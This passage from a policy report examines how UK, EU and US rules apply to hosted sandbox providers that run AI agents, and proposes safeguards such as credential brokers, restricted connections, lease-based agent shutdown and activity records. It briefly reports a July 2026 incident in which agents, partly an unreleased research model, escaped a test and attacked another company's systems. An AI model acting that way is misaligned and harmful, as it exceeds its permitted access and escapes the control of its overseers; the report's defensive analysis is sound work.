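One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each listed supplier. It can request information, investigate and inspect, and then recommend changes, including to how the supplier uses subcontractors. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. If it refuses, the overseer can make the refusal public, and national authorities can, as a last resort, require financial firms to suspend or stop using the service.

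A supplier that obstructs the overseer, for instance by withholding documents, faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months. If a supplier's turnover is €365 million a year, or €1 million a day, the maximum penalty is €10,000 a day. Over six months, that comes to about €1.8 million, or half a per cent of annual turnover. The penalty is meant to make suppliers cooperate and does not punish outages.

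| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | HM Treasury | The three European supervisory authorities |
| Companies listed | Nine by November 2026 | 19 in November 2025 |
| Can a supplier volunteer? | No | Yes |
| Local presence | An address for legal documents | A subsidiary in the EU within 12 months, for suppliers based elsewhere |
| Instructions to suppliers | Binding directions | Recommendations that a supplier may decline |
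| Financial penalties on suppliers | None | Daily payments for failing to cooperate |

The reach of European supervisors is uncertain. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that DORA's third-party list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. DORA allows inspections outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the other country's authorities do not object. These conditions could matter a good deal for a sandbox provider whose control plane is in Virginia.

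The UK regulators have signed an agreement with the European authorities to cooperate on oversight, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. The UK and EU rules are still separate, and Financier Worldwide's *Understanding the UK’s new third party oversight regime* warns suppliers that complying with the EU's DORA may not be enough in the UK.

### What stays with the bank

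In both systems, a financial firm remains responsible for its suppliers, whether or not a regulator supervises them. The rules will reach most sandbox providers through this responsibility of their financial customers.

DORA's rules are more detailed. A bank must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and give it to its supervisor on request. Before signing a contract that supports a critical or important function, the bank must consider whether it would become too dependent on one supplier or on several closely connected ones. It also needs a plan for leaving the supplier. Contracts must cover where the supplier processes data, help during incidents, termination, and, for critical functions, the bank's right to inspect and audit.

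The same contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract a critical function and on what conditions. An EU regulation from 2025 also requires the bank to assess the risks of the subcontracting chain and the supplier to monitor it. So a bank that runs important work in E2B's standard service would need to know that Google supplies the machines. Customers rarely get that information when they sign up online with a card.

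The bank must also report major incidents itself. Its first notice is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. Meeting these deadlines would be difficult if a sandbox provider took two days to explain an outage, so banks have a reason to require faster reporting in the contract.

### American and general cybersecurity rules

The United States has no comparable list. Instead, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking agencies examine a service that a bank outsources as if the bank were providing it on its own premises. Shared Assessments (2024), an industry body, quotes this rule in a submission to the UK regulators.

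In principle this law could reach a small sandbox provider sooner than the British or European rules, because nobody has to designate the company first. But the Act covers services to banks, not to every kind of financial firm, and was written with tasks such as bookkeeping and cheque processing in mind. The agencies also have to choose which of many thousands of suppliers to examine. A separate federal rule requires a bank's service provider to notify the bank as soon as possible about a computer-security incident that has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, covered services for four hours or more. Many of the recorded sandbox outages were shorter than that.

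Cybersecurity laws outside banking may apply to sandbox providers more directly. The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states implement through their own laws, covers cloud computing services, defined broadly as services that give customers on-demand remote access to a scalable, shared pool of computing resources. A hosted sandbox seems to fit that definition. The directive generally applies to companies with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover, and both Modal and Daytona report revenue well above the turnover threshold. A cloud company outside the EU that offers services there must appoint a representative in a member state.

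Covered companies must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within a month. The largest can face fines of €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A sandbox provider could therefore have legal duties in the EU even if none of its customers were banks.

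The UK has had similar but lighter rules for cloud services since 2018, overseen by the data protection regulator. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. It would also let regulators designate suppliers that essential services depend on. That power resembles the Treasury's, but extends beyond finance to sectors such as energy, transport and health.

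### A worked example

Suppose a sandbox provider called Boxwell serves five large banks in the UK and three in the EU. The banks' agents examine unusual payments and decide which ones staff should check for fraud. Boxwell rents all its machines from Google Cloud EMEA, which is on both the UK and EU lists of critical third parties, but Boxwell itself is on neither.

Whether the Treasury could designate Boxwell depends on what the banks would do without it. If they could return to their older fraud software for a day, the case for designation would be weak. If they would have to hold back millions of payments, a failure at Boxwell might well damage confidence in the financial system, and the importance of the five banks would matter more than their number. Even then, Boxwell would have no duties under the regime until the Treasury designated it, which usually takes six months from the recommendation.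 A provider's business can double in less time than that, so the market may have changed by then.

Designation in the EU looks less likely. One threshold in DORA's detailed criteria is that a supplier supports important functions at 10 per cent or more of a given category of firms. Boxwell serves three of the EU's several thousand banks. It could volunteer for oversight but would have to meet the same criteria.

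Google's designation does little to fill this gap in the UK. The rules require Google to manage risks in its supply chain, especially those from "key nth-party providers", the suppliers essential to delivering a systemic service. Boxwell is Google's customer, not its supplier. Google has to map what its own services depend on, but that map need not show that five banks' fraud checks depend on Google through Boxwell. If Google bought sandboxes from Boxwell and used them in a systemic service, it would have to take reasonable steps to make Boxwell cooperate and give the regulators information.

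Incident reports have the same weakness. The regulators accept that a designated supplier may be able to name only the affected firms it contracts with directly. After a failure at Google, the banks might receive a report because they also rent from Google, but the report would not necessarily mention Boxwell.

DORA works better here because it puts the duty on the bank. Each of the three EU banks must enter Boxwell in its register and, if the fraud checks are a critical or important function, also identify Google as the provider behind Boxwell. A supervisor who compared the three registers could find the shared dependence. UK regulators plan to collect similar data from firms, and they also watch for suppliers that may later meet the test.

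| What happens | UK critical-third-party rules | EU's DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cloud fails and Boxwell stops | Google must report if a systemic service to financial firms is seriously disrupted. Boxwell has no duty | Banks report if the incident is major. Google is under oversight, and Boxwell has duties only by contract |
| Boxwell's control plane fails | No supplier has a duty, so the banks must cope | Banks report if the incident is major, and Boxwell must help as the contract requires |
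| An intruder steals the banks' passwords from Boxwell | The same | The same |
| An agent in a working Boxwell sandbox attacks a software company | Not covered | Not covered |

If Boxwell is large enough, NIS2 could add direct duties for it in the second and third cases. A bank that bought its sandboxes from Google instead would deal directly with a supervised supplier, but the UK's duties would apply only if the regulators counted those sandboxes as part of a systemic service.

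### Continuity and conduct

The last row of that table describes roughly what happened in July 2026. The sandbox on Modal kept running throughout. The UK rules define an incident as an event that seriously disrupts a systemic service, or that affects a designated supplier's operations in a way that endangers the assets of the financial firms it serves. An intruder who uses a working sandbox against an outsider does neither. Even if Modal had been a designated supplier and Hugging Face a bank, the attack would have counted as an incident only if the bank had been Modal's customer and the harm had come through Modal's access to the bank's assets.

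The Bank of England's *SS6/24* (2024) states that the overall objective of the rules for critical third parties is to manage risks from a failure or disruption of a supplier's services. So a provider could comply fully, with tested backups and prompt reports, and keep a harmful agent online more reliably than before.

The separation isn't total. The Bank of England's guidance gives the example of several firms that rely on one AI model from a designated supplier. If the model's performance deteriorated, all of them might make the same bad decisions at once, and the regulators would treat that as a danger to the system. The regulators also have broad power to give directions. If agents in a designated company's sandboxes were disrupting financial markets, a regulator could probably order the company to shut them down, and the legal immunity would protect it from claims by customers whose harmless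 work was also stopped. No regulator is known to have used the power this way, and it would not apply to an undesignated provider such as E2B.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, do not apply to a company that only rents out sandboxes, because it does not supply a model. They apply to companies that put those models on the EU market. These companies must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, they must also test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

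For an incident like the one in July, the Act is therefore more likely to apply to OpenAI than to Modal, though even that is arguable. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. But the agents also used a model that OpenAI was already selling, and the effects reached well beyond the laboratory. The wording of the exemption does not settle whether it still applies once a test has escaped onto other companies' machines.

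### Is direct supervision worth it?

The regulators' case rests on what individual banks cannot do. A bank can negotiate a good contract with Google, but it can't inspect Google on behalf of every other bank, or judge what would happen if all of them tried to leave together. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system", according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. Problems at suppliers were the leading cause of the operational incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2022 and 2023. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* also mentions the cloud outage of October 2025, which affected many financial firms.

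Technology companies' replies to the consultation showed that some did not understand how a fault in their services could spread through the financial system. The regulators also thought that suppliers might not know what their customers used the services for. This applies strongly to sandbox providers such as Boxwell, which sees commands and network traffic but may not know that a payment depends on them.

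Only one of the 62 respondents rejected the regime's aim. It argued that there was no evidence that suppliers needed to become more resilient, and it doubted that financial regulators were competent to oversee them. The first objection is hard to maintain after the outages in Virginia and London. The second is fairer, because financial supervisors know banks, and the faults that stopped those clouds were in address records, server leases and generator controllers.

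The regulators estimate that the rules will bring the UK a net benefit of between £5 million and £62 million a year. The range is wide because nobody knows how many failures the rules will prevent. The regulators cite three past incidents, at Royal Bank of Scotland (about £158 million in 2023 prices), Tesco's bank (£23 million) and TSB (£388 million). All three happened at banks, so they show how much a banking failure can cost, but not how often supervising an outside supplier would prevent one. Twelve respondents said that the regulators had underestimated the costs of the rules, though none supplied a better figure.

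The estimate also assumes that suppliers are large. The regulators argue that compliance will cost little relative to the operating budgets of the companies they are likely to designate, many of which are already preparing for rules like DORA. That argument is convincing for Google but much less so for a sandbox specialist. One respondent estimated that the legal work of updating contracts would alone cost about £1 million. The regulators replied that suppliers can make the changes when contracts come up for renewal, but £1 million would be a noticeable expense for E2B, whose last announced funding round raised $21 million.

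Costs like these could entrench the largest companies. Twelve respondents feared that customers would treat designation as a mark of quality and favour designated suppliers, which the regulators call a "halo effect". The rules forbid suppliers from presenting designation as an endorsement, but nine respondents doubted that this would be enough. Five others thought the extra burden would instead put designated companies at a disadvantage, and seven asked whether suppliers might stop offering some services to banks to avoid that burden.

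The regulators consider both effects unlikely. They may be right about the clouds, since British customers rarely switch anyway, but sandboxes are easier to switch. A bank's compliance department that must justify each supplier would find it easier to approve a sandbox from AWS, which already answers to the regulators, than one from a company with 60 employees. If many banks did so, fewer companies would run the banks' agents, and more of that work would depend directly on the same few clouds.

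False assurance is a more immediate danger, because it does not depend on how the market responds. The regulators say that a designated supplier is not inherently more resilient than its competitors. A designated supplier must share its test results and a version of its yearly self-assessment with the financial firms it serves. Boxwell is not a financial firm, so it has no right to see them, even though all its sandboxes run on Google's machines. Its salespeople could still truthfully tell a bank that Boxwell runs on infrastructure supervised by the Bank of England, and the bank would have to find out for itself that nobody supervises the control plane.

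## Which changes would help, and at what cost?

The easiest useful changes are ones that customers and providers can make without a new law. They include keeping passwords out of the sandbox, restricting what it can contact, and having a way to cut off an agent while the provider's control plane is down. Checking customers' identities would help investigators trace misuse but would not prevent outages. Several options reduce one problem by making another worse.

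### Moving work between providers

A portable sandbox is one that a customer can restart at another provider. Files and disk images already move fairly easily, but saved memory doesn't, so the agent has to record its progress in another form. If it copied its files to outside storage every ten minutes, for example, a failure would erase at most ten minutes of work on them. It would also need to log each payment or email just before sending it, to avoid repeating it after a restart.

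Portability is useful when a provider closes, as Runloop's customers found, but there is weaker evidence that switching to a backup helps during an outage. In Google's London failure, workloads moving to neighbouring zones used up the spare capacity there. A customer can find some problems by regularly running real jobs on the backup, but no single customer can test what happens when everyone moves at once. If providers agreed on a common format for saved memory, they would probably have to use similar virtual machine software, and a flaw in that software would then affect more providers.

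### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

A customer can keep an access key in a separate program, called a credential broker, instead of giving it to the agent. The sandbox sends the broker a request without the key. The broker checks the request against the customer's rules, adds the key and forwards the request, so the key never enters the sandbox. Where this is impractical, the customer can issue a key that expires after, say, 15 minutes.

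Making credentials expire quickly would help a good deal. Most of the tokens leaked through tj-actions soon stopped working, but LiteLLM's exposed master key still let an intruder in after 136 days.

Even with a broker, intruders can request anything that the agent could for as long as they control the sandbox. If the execution provider runs the broker, someone who breaks into the control plane may still reach the keys. The customer can run it instead, but then has one more service to maintain, and the agents can do little when it fails.

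Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to start by listing every agent and its credentials, then review any credential that gives access beyond the environment the agent was built for. Many companies would struggle to make even the list, as many of CircleCI's customers apparently did.

### Restricting connections by default

Providers that allow all outbound access by default could instead limit new sandboxes to the main package registries and let customers add other addresses. They could also require customers to confirm before letting strangers run code.

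These defaults would have hampered both the July 2026 intrusion and the October LiteLLM malware. But any permitted connection can become a way out, as OpenAI's package service did.

Restrictions can also cause outages, as Modal's faulty allowlist update did in April 2026. A customer whose first download fails may permit everything. If only one provider adopts strict defaults, it may lose business to a competitor that is easier to use. This is one reason for providers to agree on a minimum standard or for a regulator to set one.

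### Stopping an agent when the control plane is down

A lease can stop an agent without the control plane. The machine that hosts the sandbox lets it run for a fixed period, then pauses it unless a renewal arrives. If the operator loses contact with the agent, the agent stops when the lease runs out.

The lease period is hard to choose. If renewals had passed through the control plane, E2B's 29-minute failure in June 2026 would have paused every agent with a ten-minute lease, including those working properly. A one-hour lease, renewed every five minutes, would have outlasted the failure, but it could also have left a misbehaving agent running for an hour. Recovery could be slow if many leases expired together, as in the AWS outage of October 2025. If the provider allowed it, customers could avoid some of these problems by sending renewals directly to the host machines and spreading them out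 over time.

A simpler method is to switch off the credential broker. The agent's code may keep running, but it can no longer use the bank account or email service behind the broker. Any company can do this without its provider's help. Chan and colleagues call systems that let someone intervene in an agent's actions "oversight layers", and note that these are useful even if few others adopt them. Lowenstein Sandler says companies should test their ability to disable an agent. They also need to protect that ability, since an intruder who can stop a company's agents could shut down its business.

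### Checking who the customer is

The United States has spent almost six years on a plan to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American computers anonymously. Three years later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It also included a duty, based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, to report the training of certain large AI models.

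No final rule appears to have followed. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the end of the public consultation on April 29, 2024, as the latest step. Trump has since revoked Biden's order, but the 2021 order rests on a separate declaration of a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The president renewed that emergency in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), so the department could presumably still finish the rule on identity checks.

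The proposal (AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, 2024) covers any service, including free trials, that supplies basic computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. A hosted sandbox seems to be covered. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses used to manage the account. It would then have to verify the customer's identity and keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. Americans would be exempt, but only after the provider had checked that they were American.

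The rule would have important gaps for agents. It defines the customer as whoever has the contract with the provider, so if an American company builds a coding product on Modal, Modal would check that company but not the product's users. The company might have to check them itself if its product counted as a resale of computing, which could be hard to decide. The rule also would not have exposed OpenAI's role in July 2026, because OpenAI is American and its agents used a sandbox that belonged to someone else.

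The industry group i2Coalition (2024) objected on other grounds, arguing that the definition was broad enough to include everyday products such as blogging platforms and that the checks would cost far more than the government recognised. ITIF, a technology think tank, supported the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but predicted that the rules would be ineffective. Identity records would also give intruders something else to steal, which is a serious drawback after the break-ins of October 2026.

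Ansari points out that identity checks suit large customers with long computing jobs better than huge numbers of small automated requests. The number of requests matters less for sandboxes, because a provider can check an account once and then let it start a million sandboxes. Telling apart the people who share that account is harder.

Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes Cloudflare's partial answer for websites, a "Hashed User ID" that lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. A hash is a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input but is hard to reverse. If a coding product attached such a code to every sandbox it started, the sandbox provider could stop one user's sandboxes without suspending the whole product or learning the user's name. This would work only if the product maker were honest,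 and a banned user could open another account. If every provider received the same code for the same person, they could also use it to track that person's work.

American policy has concentrated on China's access to AI chips. A January rule makes some chip exports to China conditional on customer checks against unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). In November the government also began to require licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for the amount of computing is based on the combined processing power of those chips. Sandboxes that run scripts on ordinary processors would not count towards it.

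Two broader proposals remain open. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, instead wants the law to require major American cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and report questionable behaviour, a call he renewed on December 8, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Microsoft would have to comply too, but it could absorb the cost more easily than a specialist sandbox provider.

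### Records and emergency contacts

Providers could keep a basic record of each sandbox: which account started it, who sent it commands, which addresses it contacted and when it stopped. They would not need to keep the customer's code or files. The logs that Hugging Face recovered from the sandbox after the July 2026 intrusion show why such records are useful. An agent that controls its sandbox may be able to delete logs stored there, so the provider should keep its own copy elsewhere.

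Past cases suggest roughly how long to keep the records. OpenAI identified its agents 11 days after they first used the sandbox on Modal. CircleCI took 19 days from the first infection to work out how its intruder got in. Thirty days of records would have covered both investigations, but tracing everyone who might have copied LiteLLM's exposed key would have required nearly five months' worth.

Storing connection records need not cost much. E2B has started about two billion sandboxes in six months. If each made 50 connections and each connection took 200 bytes to record, the total would be 20 terabytes, a small amount for a cloud company. The loss of privacy is a bigger drawback, because the records would show which clinics, banks and newspapers a customer's agents had contacted.

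Records are more useful if the right person asks for them quickly. With a shared list of emergency contacts, Hugging Face could have sent the attacking addresses to every large provider and AI laboratory, which could then have searched their own records. A quick warning, such as Wiz's to Northflank, can also limit theft. But providers would have to check who was calling, because a competitor could use false reports to get another company's agents suspended.

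Formal incident reporting is slower. A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents, but the requirement takes effect only once detailed rules are issued. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reports that the responsible agency delayed those rules until May 2026. The incident reports go to the government, so providers would still need a way to warn one another directly. Lowenstein Sandler also recommends that companies rehearse an incident in which their own agents are the attackers and the companies don't know it.

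### Designation, competition and public sandboxes

Governments could designate the most important execution providers as critical third parties. Existing duties on critical third parties mainly address outages, so governments would have to add others to deal with misuse, such as answering urgent requests and preserving evidence. To limit the burden on small specialists, a regulator could ask every provider for a few things, such as an emergency contact and the name of its underlying cloud, and fully supervise only those that essential services could not replace in time.

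Competition policy can make it easier for customers to leave a provider. Authorities could require providers to return customers' files and images in a usable form and to disclose shared infrastructure. The EU has designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest platforms, according to a December 8, 2026 headline in The News International. The Act requires gatekeepers to let users take their data elsewhere. But easier switching adds little resilience if the new provider rents from the same cloud region as the old one.

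A government could also run sandboxes for hospitals and other public services, perhaps using E2B's open-source code. Those services would then have a fallback if a commercial provider failed or closed. The government would need permanent engineering staff, and an attacker who broke in could reach many essential services at once. Officials might also gain access to work that they could otherwise see only with a court order.

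### The options compared

The ratings in this table are judgements, since nobody appears to have measured how much each change would help sandbox customers.

| Measure | Outages | Compromise | Undetected misuse | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable work and tested failover | Helps a lot if the backup is independent | Helps customers leave, but adds credentials | Little effect | Duplicate actions, uneven security settings |
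| Short-lived credentials outside the sandbox | Can worsen | Helps a lot | Limits the damage | The broker can fail |
| Authentication and restricted outbound access by default | Can worsen slightly | Helps | Limits the damage | Blocks some legitimate work |
| Independent way to stop agents | Helps operators keep control, but may stop healthy agents | Helps | Helps once someone notices | Sabotage, false stops |
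| Customer identification | No effect | Adds data to steal | Helps tracing | Privacy, cost to small providers |
| Retained activity records | Helps explain failures | Helps investigation | Helps tracing | Privacy |
| Incident reports and emergency contacts | Helps a little | Helps | Helps | False reports |
| Designation | Helps | Helps | Little effect without new duties | Favours large companies |
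| Competition policy | Helps if it reduces shared dependence | Limits the reach of one break-in | Makes supervision harder | More companies to oversee |
| Public provision | Helps as a backup | Creates a new target | Depends on who may inspect it | Permanent staff, government access |

### More providers, harder supervision

If one provider serves every customer and a regulator learns that someone is running harmful agents there, the regulator has to contact only one company. If 20 providers of equal size replaced it, an outage or break-in at one would affect 5 per cent of customers, as long as the 20 did not share a cloud or a software flaw. But the regulator would have to reach all 20 companies, and whoever ran the agents would need only one that failed to act. If each provider independently had a 90 per cent chance of acting within an hour, the chance that all 20 did so would be 0.9²⁰,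 or about 12 per cent.

A common standard could improve those odds without merging the companies. Providers could agree on the form of an urgent request, including who is making it, which account or internet address it concerns, what the evidence is and when the request expires. If this raised each provider's chance of acting in time to 99 per cent, all 20 would act in time in about 82 per cent of cases.

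But the standard could also expose otherwise separate providers to the same attack. If all 20 providers automatically obeyed any request with a valid digital signature, a thief who stole one signing key could stop every customer's agents. Something similar happened in 2011, when an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that browsers trusted to vouch for websites, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. The same danger applies to the shared certification authorities that Ansari says countries could set up under an international agreement.

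Providers could reduce the risk by checking each request against their own records and limiting how many sandboxes one request can affect. They could also pause sandboxes rather than delete them, and resume them after an hour unless a second organisation confirmed the request. But each safeguard would give a real attacker more time.

Agreeing on a message format is safer than relying on one shared service, because each provider can write its own software to handle the messages. But many companies may adopt the same free program and share its bugs, as several already share Firecracker's. It also matters who writes the standard. Rijo reports that a new coalition is taking agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, but that the coalition has not named its members. If the largest cloud companies dominate the coalition, they could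 write requirements that smaller providers cannot afford to meet.

Regulators could also centralize information about providers without centralizing the sandboxes themselves. A confidential register of each provider's cloud, control-plane region and emergency contact would show which companies were likely to fail together. An attacker could also use the register to choose targets, so the regulator would have to protect it well.

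### A bank's payment agents

A hypothetical bank, Calder Bank, uses one execution provider for agents that check suppliers' invoices against orders and pay those that match. The agents make 4,000 payments an hour, averaging £200 each, or £800,000 an hour.

Calder's most useful step would be to move the payment key into a broker on its own machines. The broker could pay only suppliers already on the bank's list, and no more than £1 million an hour. If an intruder controlled every sandbox for six and a half hours, about as long as Railway took to detect its intruder, they could send at most £6.5 million, all to businesses Calder already pays. An intruder who had the key itself could pay anyone until Calder cancelled the key.

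The bank could also restrict each sandbox to two addresses, the broker and the store of invoices. The broker could give each payment an idempotency key, so that a restarted agent would not pay twice. It could also keep a log that survives a failure at the provider. Staff could stop all the agents' payments by switching off the broker. Calder would have to run the broker at two sites, since payments would also stop if it failed.

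A four-hour outage at the provider would delay 16,000 payments. Most suppliers can wait until the afternoon, and staff could make the few urgent payments by hand, so Calder could do without a second provider. If Calder used the same agents to pay wages, a small backup system of its own would be easier to justify.

Other measures need the provider's agreement. Calder could ask for 30 days of activity records, the name of the underlying cloud and prompt notice of any break-in. Lowenstein Sandler suggests checking whether a supplier's contract also requires it to tell the customer when an incident that began elsewhere on a shared platform affects them. A large bank can negotiate such terms, but a shop owner who signs up with a card probably can't, so only a general rule or an industry standard would protect both.

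Calder cannot find out by itself whether four other banks use the same provider, or whether the available backups could handle all five at once. A financial regulator could work this out from the banks' supplier records and require a joint test.

Banks also have to agree on how to recognise a genuine payment agent. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports that banks and card networks are racing to verify who or what is spending money. Chan and colleagues note that an agent's identity is useful only if others recognise it, so Calder would gain little from inventing its own system. If a thief who had misused Calder's agents moved to a new provider, Calder could block the thief at its broker, but it would need the new provider to shut down the thief's sandboxes.
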